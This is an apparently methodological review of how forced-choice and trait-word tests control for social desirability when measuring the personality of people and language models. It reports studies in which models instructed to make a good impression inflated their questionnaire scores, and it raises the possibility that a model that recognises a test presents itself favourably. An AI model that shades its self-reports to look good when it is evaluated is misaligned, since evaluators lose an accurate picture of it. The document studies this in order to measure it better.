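| Pair offered | Word-driven model | Conduct-driven model | Mixed model |
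|---|---|---|---|
| candid or tactful | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| candid or evasive | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| blunt or tactful | 5% | 95% | 27% |
| blunt or evasive | 50% | 95% | 73% |

All three models choose "candid" over "evasive" 95% of the time, so that pair alone doesn't show why they chose "candid". The choice between "blunt" and "tactful" is much more informative, because the word-driven model switches to "tactful" while the conduct-driven model still chooses "blunt".

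In the earlier choice model, the log-odds of a choice were the sum of a difference in disposition and a weighted difference in desirability. Let *C* be the model's lean towards candour over tact, and let *V* be the effect of replacing a blaming label with a praising one. If *V* is the same for both kinds of conduct, the log-odds of choosing candour in the four pairs, from top to bottom, are:

*L*₁ = *C*,  *L*₂ = *C* + *V*,  *L*₃ = *C* − *V*,  *L*₄ = *C*

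The tester can then estimate the two effects:

*C* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃ + *L*₄) / 4

*V* = (*L*₂ − *L*₃) / 2

For the mixed model, the four log-odds are 0.99, 2.94, −0.99 and 0.99, so *C* = 0.98 and *V* = 1.97. The model's lean towards candour multiplies the odds of choosing candour by about 2.7, while a more flattering label multiplies them by about 7.2. With 200 independent trials per pair, the margins of error would be roughly 0.2 for *C* and 0.35 for *V*.

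Comparing *L*₁ with *L*₄ provides a check on the words. If they differ by more than chance, the gap in loading between "candid" and "blunt" isn't the same size as the gap between "tactful" and "evasive". Equal gaps in rated desirability would help, but they might not be enough. *The evaluative face of a descriptive model* relates Peabody's dimensions to agency and communion, the two kinds of favourable trait mentioned with Paulhus's later work. "Candid" seems to lean towards agentic praise and "tactful" towards communal, and a model could respond more strongly to one than to the other.

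One set of four words can't support a general conclusion, because any quirk of "evasive" would affect both estimates. A tester would need many sets, covering contrasts such as thoroughness and brevity or caution and boldness, and could then average *C* within each kind of conduct and *V* across all sets. The plain descriptions provide a second estimate of *C*. If the model favours candour about as strongly when it sees only descriptions, the estimate from the labels is more believable.

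The usual trait-choice procedure would also need two changes. The messages have to contain flawed work, since a request for a recipe gives the model no chance to be candid or tactful. The judge should see the same plain descriptions in every condition, so that any bias it has towards nicer words doesn't become part of *V*.

### What existing tests of language models have varied

No published study of language models seems to have crossed conduct with loading in this way. The closest is probably *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which reworded 84 statements from two questionnaires, one on the Big Five and one on personal values. It replaced trait words with descriptions of behaviour, so that "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

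They aimed to make the traits harder to recognise, not to remove praise or blame, and the new version of "talkative" sounds more critical than the old one. The study is still useful evidence on an obvious objection to neutral descriptions, that a model may recognise the trait anyway and choose as if it had seen the word.

The eight models could often tell which trait a statement measured. When Song and colleagues asked them whether each Big Five statement measured a given trait, the models' accuracy score (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.85 to 0.68. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 0.70 to 0.63.

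After even this modest rewording, the trait that a Big Five statement was meant to measure explained 24% of the variation in a model's scores, down from 49%. For values, the fall from 53% to 43% was less certain. Models may have answered the original statements consistently partly because they recognised what the statements measured, but the reworded statements may also have had less in common with each other.

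The researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The share of variation explained by the intended value rose from 42% to 61% with the original values statements but stayed at 45% with the reworded ones. This suggests that instruction tuning strengthens the link between answers and the intended value mainly when questions are recognisable, and trait names are highly recognisable.

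Recognition is less of a problem for swapped labels than for plain descriptions. If a model recognises "evasive" as an unkind word for tact and chooses it because it prefers tact, it is responding to conduct. For descriptions, the tester could ask the model in a separate conversation to name the trait each one describes, then check whether its preferences are stronger for the traits it names correctly.

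*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) also held conduct fixed but varied the narrator's emotion, adding a positive or negative one to descriptions of moral situations. Across seven models, positive emotions raised ratings of how acceptable the action was by up to 1.21 points on a 7-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. More capable models shifted less. The result suggests that a neutral description also needs neutral text around it, although the study tested emotions rather than trait labels.

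### Honesty and manipulation

"Honest" and "manipulative" are much harder to separate from their evaluative loading than "candid" and "tactful" are. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) chose 57 pairs of words opposite in both description and evaluation, including "honest" and "dishonest". When people judged how similar the words were in meaning, "honest–dishonest", "moral–immoral" and "fair–unfair" formed a separate group, which they called Values. Replacing "honest" with "fair" or "moral" would keep the praise, and no common insult simply means "tells the truth".

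A tester can still get rid of the two words. These descriptions have nearly the same wording and contain no obvious praise or blame:

- Honest conduct: "When the assistant recommends something, it mentions the facts that might change the user's mind."
- Manipulative conduct: "When the assistant recommends something, it omits the facts that might change the user's mind."

The second description is probably milder than "manipulative", but it is also less specific. A salesperson who leaves out a product's weak points fits it, and so does a busy adviser who keeps things short. To describe manipulation more exactly, the tester has to add details, and each one is likely to make the conduct look worse:

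| Description | How people might judge it | Is it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the user reasons to accept its recommendation | Neutral or good | No |
| Omits facts that might change the user's mind | Somewhat bad | Sometimes |
| Omits those facts because the user would refuse if they knew them, and hides that it has done so | Bad | Usually |

The judgments in the table are guesses that a tester would need to check with raters. If they are roughly right, rewording can remove the disapproval caused by the word "manipulative" but not the disapproval caused by the behavior, which readers will still recognize in the last description. If the tester deletes the hidden omission from that description to make it neutral, the model is no longer choosing whether to manipulate anyone.

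The desirability ratings in the 2020 study fit this argument in part. The table shows how far some of the questionnaire's scales were from neutral before and after rewording. (The published averages seem to use a scale from 0 to 8, so these figures take 4 as neutral.)

| Scale | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement striving | +1.72 | +0.08 |
| Cooperative | +1.28 | −0.21 |
| Orderly | +1.06 | +0.19 |
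| Moral | +1.63 | +0.83 |
| Sympathetic | +1.86 | +1.29 |
| Anxious | −1.42 | −1.05 |

Rewording removed nearly all of the praise from achievement striving but only about half from morality and less than a third from sympathy. But cooperation became slightly undesirable, so a trait that involves treating others well can lose its praise. Anxiety kept most of its blame even though it isn't a moral fault. The writers may also have tried harder with some scales than with others.

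A more radical view is that trait words are entirely evaluative. *Are Some Rabbits More Competent and Warm Than Others?* describes a theory in which psychological descriptions directly express a person's social value, and endorses it in the subtitle. Peabody's sets are a reason to doubt that this is true of all trait words, because "thrifty" and "stingy" clearly share some descriptive meaning even though they differ in value. The view is more plausible for words such as "good" and "immoral", which describe very little.

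Saucier and colleagues suggest that non-evaluative scales are most useful when the focus isn't on highly desirable or undesirable traits. To study those traits, researchers can add a separate measure of evaluation. A tester studying honesty therefore shouldn't keep softening the descriptions until the model has no reason to prefer one. If a model rejects hidden omission because it disapproves of it, that preference reflects a standard the tester wants to know about, so *C* should include it.

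Neutral descriptions therefore help most in ruling out the explanation that a model chooses "honest" because the word sounds good. They help less if the model presents itself well because it has recognised a test, since it can usually work out which description would look better. Bäckström and Björklund acknowledge the same limit in people, who can still present themselves strategically. It is still unclear whether neutral wording helps when the situation itself, such as a job application, rewards a good impression.

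## How forced-choice tests resist faking in people

People applying for a job have a reason to pick the answer that looks better, no matter how neutrally the tester words the answers. Forced-choice questionnaires are meant to remove that reason by offering only answers that look equally good.

### The Edwards Personal Preference Schedule

Allen Edwards showed in a 1953 study that people tend to claim desirable traits. He also designed the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, which measures 15 needs, such as achievement, order and affiliation, that he took from the psychologist Henry Murray. One of its statements is "I like to do new and different things", according to *Edwards Personal Preference Schedule (revised)*, the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the 1959 edition.

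Edwards collected desirability ratings for the statements, then made 210 pairs of statements that had similar ratings but measured different needs. Respondents chose the statement in each pair that was more like them. Edwards reasoned that if neither statement looked better, respondents would have nothing to gain by faking.

The statements in each pair were not matched exactly for desirability, and Traub describes several studies of the effects. Edwards himself found that the remaining gap in desirability between two statements correlated at 0.40 with how often people chose one over the other, which accounts for about 16% of the variation between pairs.

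Corah and colleagues (1958) tested the matching more directly. They showed 80 judges 30 of the pairs and asked which statement in each was more socially desirable. In 20 pairs, the judges significantly favoured one statement. For a pair to reach significance at the usual 5% level, roughly 50 of the 80 judges had to choose the same statement, and chance would produce one or two such pairs. The judges' preferences also correlated highly with the choices of another group that had answered the questionnaire normally. Corah and colleagues concluded that a statement's meaning can change when it appears next to another. Feldman and Corah (1960) got similar results with a shorter set of more closely matched pairs.

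*A further look at social desirability* cites Feldman and Corah's result as proof that matching fails, because people are better at noticing which of two statements is more desirable when they see them side by side. This seems too strong, since the result shows that people still have a preference within matched pairs, but not that the preference is nearly as large as it would be in a random pair.

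Other critics doubted that one set of ratings could suit everybody. Messick (1960) analysed how 118 hospital patients had rated 42 of the statements and found nine dimensions of desirability where Edwards had assumed one, so two statements could have the same average rating but appeal to different people. In Diers, *The stability of social desirability judgments* (1958), 226 Canadian students, 70 Hungarian students and 40 young offenders rated the same statements. Their ratings all correlated significantly with Edwards's American ones, but the pairs were adequately matched only for the Canadian students. The Hungarians rated order and aggression higher, and affiliation lower, than the North Americans did. Pairs matched for one group may therefore be mismatched for another even when the two groups' ratings are highly correlated, which is a reason to be careful about testing a language model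 with pairs matched on people's ratings.

It also wasn't clear what the questionnaire measured once desirability was controlled. Traub describes a study of 25 nurses whose self-descriptions correlated at 0.90 with their descriptions of a socially desirable person. Their scores on Edwards's questionnaire correlated at only 0.01 with the desirable description, but also at only 0.03 with their self-descriptions. Matching had removed the desirability and apparently everything else the nurses said about themselves. After a decade of research, Stricker (1963), in *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule*, similarly concluded that the questionnaire had reduced the influence of desirability, but that there was little reason to think its scales measured the needs they were named after. The main exception was the achievement scale, which was related to academic achievement.

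### Why the format should work

An applicant who has to rank "I am reliable", "I am friendly" and "I am calm" can't claim all three equally, as a rating scale would allow. If all three look equally good to an employer, no order makes a better impression than any other, and the applicant may as well answer honestly. This argument depends on four conditions:

- The respondent sees no better answer for the job in view.
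- The respondent values the same things as the people who rated the statements.
- The statements still seem equally desirable when the respondent compares them side by side.
- A respondent who can't tell which answer looks better falls back on the truth, and doesn't answer at random or pick whichever option comes first.

The condition about the job is probably the hardest to meet, because matching statements on general desirability does not ensure it. "I am reliable" and "I am friendly" may be equally good things to say about a neighbour, but someone applying to be an accountant will see that "I am reliable" is the better choice.

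Cao (2016) tested resistance to faking with questionnaires about vocational interests in *Examining the fakability of forced-choice individual differences measures*. The 1,559 respondents had a particular job in mind and exaggerated their interest in the kind of work that matched it. Forced choice reduced the exaggeration of other interests, but not of the matching one, which is the one an employer would care about. Lane, in an older thesis on biographical questionnaires, found that the desirability of an answer for a specific occupation explained about 20% of the variation in faking.

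A language model that must choose between "methodical" and "conservative" for its role as an assistant is in the same position as the accountant.

Matching two options for desirability removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't make the respondent think carefully about the answer. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so their choice between well-matched options may reflect neither desirability nor disposition.

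### Scoring a choice

Modern forced-choice questionnaires often use Thurstonian item response scoring, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Take a pair from the questionnaire by Okada and colleagues. Statement A is "Treat all people equally", which measures agreeableness, and statement B is "Complete tasks successfully", which measures conscientiousness. The scoring model works as follows:

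1. Each statement has a utility for the respondent, roughly how well it seems to describe them. The utility is *aθ*, where *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait, in standard deviations from the average, and *a* is the statement's loading, or how strongly it reflects the trait. The loading is negative if agreeing with the statement indicates less of the trait.
2. The respondent tends to choose the statement with the higher utility. A single choice therefore reveals the probable sign of the difference between the utilities, but not its size.
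3. Each pair has a threshold, *κ*, which is the lead that A needs over B before the respondent is equally likely to choose either.
4. A computer estimates the loadings and thresholds from many respondents, then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's whole set of choices.

For a choice between two statements, this gives:

ln[*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *a*(A)*θ*(A) − *a*(B)*θ*(B) − *κ*

Here *θ*(A) is the respondent's level of the trait that A measures. (Okada and colleagues let respondents answer on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", so each of their pairs has six thresholds. They also rescale the difference in utility.)

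Suppose both loadings are 1 and a respondent's trait levels are 1.5 for agreeableness and 0.5 for conscientiousness. The utilities then differ by 1.0, and with a threshold of zero, the respondent chooses A 73% of the time.

Suppose that "Complete tasks successfully" sounds a little better than its partner when people see the two together, and that this adds 0.8 to its utility for everyone. The log-odds fall to 0.2, and the respondent chooses A only 55% of the time. A respondent who was average on both traits would now choose A just 31% of the time. The scorer can see this shift in the whole group's answers, estimate a threshold of 0.8, and add it to 0.2 to recover the true difference of 1.0. Without this correction, the scorer would conclude that the two traits differed by only 0.2.

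The threshold corresponds to *w*[*D*(A) − *D*(B)] in the earlier choice model, with the sign reversed. It can correct for any desirability gap that the matching missed, including the kind that Corah and colleagues found, as long as the gap affects everyone equally. If some respondents care more than others about looking good, one threshold can't be right for all of them. The threshold is also wrong if the tester estimates it from anonymous volunteers and applies it to job candidates who feel more pressure to look good. If the volunteers felt no pull towards B and the candidates feel a pull of 0.8, the scorer will mistake that pull for conscientiousness.

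Thresholds can also absorb real differences between traits. The scale sets the average respondent at zero on every trait, so the scores show only how respondents differ from each other. If everyone in the group really were more conscientious than agreeable, the thresholds would absorb that difference and the scores wouldn't show it.

Counting how often a respondent picks each trait would be simpler, but the counts don't allow comparison between respondents. Everyone has the same number of choices to distribute, so a person high on every trait can get the same counts as a person low on every trait.

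### The conflict between matching and mixed keying

Thurstonian scoring is meant to solve that problem, but it needs the right pairs. For example, two respondents might differ by exactly one standard deviation on both traits, with all loadings having a size of 1 and all thresholds at zero.

| Respondent | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Difference in utility, both statements positive | Difference in utility, B negative |
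|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When both statements indicate high levels of their traits, Ana and Ben are equally likely to choose A, and we could not tell from any number of such pairs that Ana is higher on both traits. If B indicates low conscientiousness, as "Shirk my duties" does, its utility is −*θ*(B). The difference in utility is then the sum of the two traits, so Ana will choose A much more often than Ben.

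Pairs like this, which combine a positive statement with a negative one, have mixed keying. They are informative about a respondent's overall level, but their statements are usually badly matched in desirability. For example, "Treat all people equally" sounds much better than "Shirk my duties". In *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a questionnaire can have both enough mixed keying and enough matching. They built four forced-choice questionnaires from one pool of statements, varying the amount of each, and gave them to people in a two-wave experiment.

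The questionnaires with stricter matching were harder to fake, while those with more mixed keying agreed better with ordinary rating-scale scores. All four were about equally reliable, and Li and colleagues concluded that a compromise between the two is possible. They cite simulations by Lee and colleagues (2022) in which 20% mixed blocks were enough for reliable scores if the statements measured their traits well. Going above 60% helped little more.

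In Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, 40% of the pairs are mixed, but all of these involve neuroticism and stop being mixed if the researcher scores emotional stability instead. If the loadings were also equal, raising someone's score in the desirable direction on all five traits would not change any choice probability. In practice the loadings differ, so the questionnaire gives some information about a respondent's overall level, but probably less than one would expect from 40% mixed pairs.

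This is the statistical version of the earlier problem with matched trait words. A model's choices between such words can show which virtues it favours, but they give little evidence of how virtuous it is.

### How much faking remains

Researchers usually measure faking with instructed faking, an experiment that compares the answers people give when told to be honest with those given when told to make a good impression. *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?* (Wetzel, Frick and Brown, 2020) is one of the most useful of these studies because it varied both the response format and how closely the items were matched on social desirability.

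Researchers randomly assigned 1,867 people in Germany to one of three versions of a Big Five questionnaire. One group ranked the statements within 20 matched triplets, such as "I am not interested in other people's problems", "I am a loner" and "I dislike myself". A second group got the same questionnaire, except that a desirable statement replaced one of the statements in seven of the triplets. In this example, "I warm up to others quickly" replaced "I am a loner". The third group rated each statement separately. Everyone first answered honestly, then as if applying for a master's degree in psychology. The instructions described the ideal candidate as conscientious, outgoing, emotionally stable, curious and helpful.

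People faked in all three versions, but much less in the matched one. On each trait, the shift was 0.49 to 0.93 standard deviations smaller with matched triplets than with ratings. The seven unmatched triplets increased the shift by 0.67 for agreeableness, 0.38 for extraversion and 0.21 for conscientiousness, the three traits whose statements had gained a more desirable wording.

Wetzel and colleagues also asked experts to fill in the questionnaire exactly as the ideal candidate would. For conscientiousness, the results were:

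| Version | Rise when participants faked | Rise when experts gave ideal answers | Participants' rise as a share of the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched triplets | 0.47 | 0.74 | 64% |
| Some triplets unmatched | 0.63 | 0.78 | 81% |
| Rating scale | 1.62 | 3.06 | 53% |

Even perfect fakers could raise their scores on the matched triplets by only 0.74. Participants achieved a slightly larger share of the possible increase on the triplets than on the rating scale. This suggests that forced choice works largely by limiting how far a score can move, not by making people answer more honestly, though the calculation covers only one trait.

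Matching the triplets also doesn't seem to have led people to answer truthfully. Their faked and honest scores correlated at 0.13 to 0.36 across the five traits, hardly better than the 0.19 to 0.31 for ratings. Wetzel and colleagues also tested how well the scores predicted outcomes such as health and social activities. Where experts had expected a relationship, the average correlation fell from about 0.2 under honest instructions to about 0.10 under faking in all three groups. Correlations that the experts hadn't predicted averaged about the same, between 0.09 and 0.12.

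### What the meta-analyses found

A single experiment with such explicit instructions may be unusual, so it helps to look at meta-analyses, which pool many studies. *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) probably makes the fairest comparison, because it includes only studies that used matching forced-choice and rating-scale versions of a test. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations on average and rating-scale scores by 0.75, so forced choice removed about 45% of the inflation. For traits that were desirable in the situation, which people had most reason to fake, the rises were 0.61 and 0.99, a reduction of only about 38%.

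Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found a much smaller average rise for forced choice, 0.06 across 43 studies. The rise was zero for neuroticism and openness and 0.23 for conscientiousness. Tests with balanced desirability resisted faking better, and scores on job-relevant traits rose more than scores on other traits.

The figure of 0.06 is hard to take at face value. More than 120,000 of the participants came from one study of an American military test. In that study, the group meant to answer honestly took the test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research. If they thought their answers counted, both groups had a reason to fake, and the difference between their scores would be small even if the test was easy to fake.

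Another meta-analysis, covering 82 samples and 106,266 people, separated experiments from real hiring. In experiments that tested the same people twice, faking raised conscientiousness scores by 0.47 and emotional stability scores by 0.42, after correction for measurement error. Real applicants scored 0.43 higher on conscientiousness, but the differences on the other four traits were close to zero or negative. This fits the condition about the job in view, since nearly every employer wants conscientious staff.

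It also makes forced choice look less effective for conscientiousness, the trait that matters most to employers. Wetzel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Birkeland and colleagues (2006), which found a rise of 0.45 in conscientiousness among applicants who took rating-scale tests. The two figures come from different jobs and applicants, and the methods of correction may differ, so they don't show that forced choice failed to reduce faking. Speer and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence that it helps.

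Scoring also seems to matter. Among experiments that tested the same people twice, conscientiousness rose by 1.27 when a respondent's scores had to add up to a fixed total, but by 0.49 when the format relaxed this rule. The larger figure comes from only 366 people.

Lower inflation is useful, but a tester also needs scores that rank people correctly. If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would still be correct. The evidence on whether forced choice preserves the ranking better than rating scales is mixed. Speer and colleagues found that forced-choice scores predicted outcomes better than rating-scale scores when people were faking, and about equally well overall. In an experiment by Christiansen and colleagues (2005), described by Wetzel and colleagues, people imagined applying for a customer service job. Their forced-choice scores correlated moderately with their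 supervisors' ratings of their performance, while their rating-scale scores didn't correlate at all. But Heggestad and colleagues (2006) found that forced choice was no better than rating scales at preserving the ranking, and Wetzel and colleagues' own results agree.

Speer and colleagues' result deserves the most weight because it pools several studies. But even when a matched test produces less flattering scores, the remaining differences between respondents may not be real.

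### How trait-choice tests compare

The human research concerns questionnaires that differ from the one-word trait-choice test in several ways. (The test publisher Hogrefe notes in *Faking Personality Assessment* that AI systems also found forced-choice formats harder to fake, but this too concerns questionnaires.)

| Feature | Matched forced-choice questionnaires | One-word trait-choice test |
|---|---|---|
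| Matching | Researchers rate the statements, then group those with similar desirability | Random pairs, most of them probably unmatched |
| Length of options | Short statements, such as "I warm up to others quickly" | Single words, such as "patient" |
| Number of traits | Usually 5, each with several statements; 15 needs in Edwards's questionnaire | 144 words, each with its own score |
| Scoring | Often Thurstonian, with loadings and a threshold for each pair | Elo, with one score per word |
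| Respondents | Hundreds or thousands of people, each answering once or twice | One model at a time, answering thousands of times |
| Evidence of validity | Correlations with other questionnaires, life outcomes and supervisors' ratings | Mainly changes in the ranking after character training |

The most obvious difference between trait-choice tests and the human tests is that few trait-choice pairs are well matched for desirability. Wetzel and colleagues found a measurable increase in faking after changing only seven of 20 triplets. The human results therefore give little reason to expect that forcing a choice will control for desirability by itself.

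Wetzel and colleagues measured conscientiousness with 14 statements, so an unusually flattering one had a limited effect on the score. In the trait-choice test, the word "methodical" is the only measure of that trait. If it sounds better or worse than the behaviour deserves, every contest it appears in is affected, and no other word corrects for it. A tester could group words such as "methodical", "systematic" and "structured" into one trait, but these may all be similarly flattering, so the group would also need some less flattering words, such as "pedantic".

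Single words are also more open to interpretation than longer statements. "Direct" could mean giving the answer first or criticising a user's work without softening it, and two models that understand it differently aren't answering the same question. A longer statement can specify which meaning is intended, but the extra detail may make it easier to see which answer suits the job.

Elo and Thurstonian scoring both turn the difference between two scores into the odds of a choice, but Elo can't separate an option's appeal from the respondent's trait. Thurstonian scoring can attempt this because many people answer the same pairs, which shows what is typical. When a single model takes the test, there are no other respondents' choices to compare with its own.

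A tester who has results from several models could make a rough version of the same correction, by subtracting each word's average score across the models. Using the earlier division of an Elo score into a part *c* from disposition and a part *s* from the word's loading, and assuming that *s* is the same in every model, this gives:

*R*ₘ(A) − *R̄*(A) = *c*ₘ(A) − *c̄*(A)

Here *R*ₘ(A) is word A's score in one model, and the bars mark averages across all the models. Krishna and colleagues' nine rankings would be enough to try this. All nine models ranked "foolish" near the bottom, so each would get a score near zero for that word, whatever the reason for its low ranking. The remaining differences in scores would show how each model differed from the others.

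The correction has the same weakness as a threshold. If one model favors desirable trait names more than the rest do, part of that preference will remain in its scores. It will then look wiser and kinder than the others, though the difference may only reflect that preference. Nine models are also a small sample for estimating what is typical, especially when their developers have trained them for similar work.

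## Desirability-matched forced choice with language models

Forced-choice questionnaires matched for desirability reduce faking in people but don't eliminate it. At least two teams have given them to language models. One compared the results with those from a rating scale, and the other also told the models to make a good impression and measured how much their scores changed.

### Ranking statements in threes

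Li, Shi and colleagues (2025, not the team that studied mixed keying in people), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models the same 120 Big Five statements in rating-scale and forced-choice formats. In the rating-scale version, models saw one statement at a time and rated its similarity to their "nature as an AI language model" from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, they ranked three statements from different traits. The researchers showed each group of three in all six possible orders and repeated the whole test with five different groupings.

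They controlled desirability only loosely. The same six models rated each statement from 1 to 10, and statements could share a group if their median ratings were within two points of each other. Two points is 22% of the width of the scale, whereas the worst-matched pair in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire differed by about 2%. If, as in the earlier examples, each point of difference on a scale from −3 to +3 shifts the log-odds by 1, a gap of 22% of the scale would raise the chance of choosing the more desirable of two statements from 50% to 79%.

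The researchers calculated a consistency index for each format, with 1 as the maximum:

| Model | Ranking in threes | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The two columns measure different things, so forced choice may not be as much more reliable as it looks here. The index for rankings takes two statements and gives the share of the six orders in which a model put the one it favored more often ahead of the other. It therefore can't fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66.

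The index for ratings compares a model's answers to statements that indicate a high level of a trait with its answers to statements that indicate a low level. A model that answered 4 to everything would get a perfect score. Llama's score of 0.33 means the two kinds of statement implied trait levels about 4.7 points apart on the 7-point scale. This would happen if Llama agreed with nearly everything or rejected nearly everything, the kind of tendency Meyer and colleagues later found in 56 models.

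Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less affected by temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They varied the temperature only for the forced-choice test, so they had no rating-scale results for comparison. The rankings of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 were very stable, while those of the two smallest models became less consistent above a temperature of 0.7.

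The models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness in both formats. The two traits scored nearly the same on the rating scale, but most models ranked conscientious statements clearly above agreeable ones. Extraversion was low to moderate on the rating scale and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues think the lower score is more accurate, since a chatbot has no need to socialize.

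That may be right, but the scoring would push the results the same way. A statement earned 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third, with the signs reversed for statements that indicate a low level of the trait. If a model usually puts conscientious statements first, another statement has to come last, so the trait scores spread apart even if the model would have rated the traits almost equally. The prompt also asked about the model's nature as an AI, and conscientiousness is an obvious virtue in an assistant. The statements were matched on general desirability, which doesn't control for how desirable a trait is in an assistant.

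The study had no condition designed to elicit flattering answers, so it shows that the format changes a model's scores but not that the format makes them less flattering.

### Honest answers and good impressions

Okada and colleagues added that condition. They tested nine models in December 2025, three each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5). The models answered as 50 invented people, or personas, whose personalities the researchers knew because they had assigned them. The procedure was:

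1. Draw a level of each Big Five trait for each persona, from a distribution in which the traits correlate as they do in people.
2. Turn the levels into a description with one sentence per trait, using words such as "extremely", "very" and "a bit" to show how strong the trait is.
3. Tell the model to answer as that person, and either to be as honest as possible or to present itself "in the best possible light".
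4. Have it respond to the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, it rates each statement from 1 to 7. In the other, it compares them in the 30 matched pairs, using the seven-point scale described earlier.
5. Estimate the persona's trait levels from the answers, using Thurstonian scoring for the pairs and a related model for the ratings.

This produced 900 completed questionnaires in each format. The researchers randomised which statement in a pair appeared on the left and kept the question order the same under both instructions.

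Answering each pair on a seven-point scale is a fairly recent variation on forced choice. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers expect it to resist faking better than a rating scale and to give more reliable scores than an either/or choice. *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales* describes the first large-scale evaluation in people, with two, four or five possible answers to each pair.

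For each persona and trait, the shift Δ is the estimated trait level under the good-impression instruction minus the level under the honest one. The effect size for a trait is:

*d* = *g* × (mean of Δ) / (standard deviation of Δ)

The mean and standard deviation are taken across the 50 personas. The multiplier *g* is −1 for neuroticism and 1 for the other traits, so a positive *d* always means a move in the desirable direction. If the personas' conscientiousness rose by 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, *d* would be 1.5.

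This *d* divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary, while most of the human research divides it by how much the respondents vary, so the units differ. A rise of 0.75 ordinary standard deviations, the human average for rating scales in Speer and colleagues' meta-analysis, would give a *d* of 0.75 if honest and faked scores correlated at 0.5, and 1.68 if they correlated at 0.9. Okada and colleagues describe the models' shifts on rating scales as comparable to those of people told to fake, but advise caution because the human studies used many different tests.

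With nine models and five traits, there were 45 comparisons in each format. On the rating scale, all 45 showed large shifts in the desirable direction. On the matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. With 50 personas, a shift has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, so the smallest shifts could be due to chance.

The researchers also averaged the shifts across traits for each model. They treat an average of up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a test when the average is above 0.5. Most models averaged above 0.5 on the rating scale. Every model's average fell substantially with matched pairs, usually to below 0.5, and it fell most for the models that had shifted most on the rating scale. Some models still averaged above 0.2. Model size didn't reliably predict which ones, since some small models barely shifted on the pairs and some large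 ones shifted measurably in both formats.

A test could resist faking simply because it doesn't measure personality, so the researchers also checked whether the honest answers recovered the assigned personalities. They correlated each estimated trait with its assigned level, treating 0.50 as acceptable and 0.70 as strong. The correlations were often higher with ratings than with matched pairs, but most models still reached at least 0.50 with matched pairs.

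### Why a small shift may not mean honest answers

The fall in effect sizes is impressive, but interpreting it poses a serious problem. These matched pairs hardly register an equal improvement in all five traits, as the discussion of mixed keying explained. A model told to make a good impression is being asked for roughly that kind of improvement, so a small shift is partly a result of the arithmetic.

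The recovery figures don't rule this out. Suppose a questionnaire measured each persona's strengths and weaknesses relative to each other perfectly, but gave no information about the persona's overall level. Its scores would still correlate with the assigned traits at about 0.74 if the traits correlate as they do in the study's personas. That is above the researchers' threshold for strong recovery. The real questionnaire probably does a little better at measuring the overall level. Anyone could check this directly with the study's published data by averaging each persona's five estimated traits, counting low neuroticism as desirable, and correlating the result with the average of the assigned traits.

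Individual answers could also change a lot even if the average shift is zero. For example, one persona might be 1 point more conscientious than agreeable, and another 1 point more agreeable than conscientious. If the model makes each look as conscientious as agreeable when it tries to impress, conscientiousness minus agreeableness falls by 1 point for the first persona and rises by 1 point for the second. The average shift is zero, but the answers no longer distinguish the two personas.

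The study uses the honest answers to compare shift and recovery. A tester who suspects a model of presenting itself well would have only the answers given under the good-impression instruction, so recovery under that instruction matters more to that tester. In Wetzel and colleagues' experiment, people's faked scores were only weakly related to their honest ones, even with desirability matching.

The comparison is also limited by length, since the rating scale produced 60 answers per questionnaire and the pairs only 30. Okada and colleagues note that this may have lowered recovery for the pairs. A rating scale with a recovery of 0.80 would be expected to fall to about 0.69 at half the length, so length alone could explain a moderate loss.

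Fewer answers also make the estimated shifts noisier, which increases the standard deviation in the formula and lowers *d*. But halving the number of answers doubles the variance of the noise, which lowers *d* by at most 29%. This can't account for most of the fall in *d* unless each comparison was also much noisier than a rating.

It's also unclear how much of the fall came from matching the statements and how much from making the models compare them. Separating the two effects would have required a third version, with the same statements in unmatched pairs. That version would be the most like a trait-choice test, which compares words without matching them. If comparison alone caused most of the fall, desirability would be less of a problem for ordinary trait-choice tests than their random pairs suggest. Wetzel and colleagues' results with partly unmatched triplets make that unlikely for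 people, but nobody seems to have checked with models.

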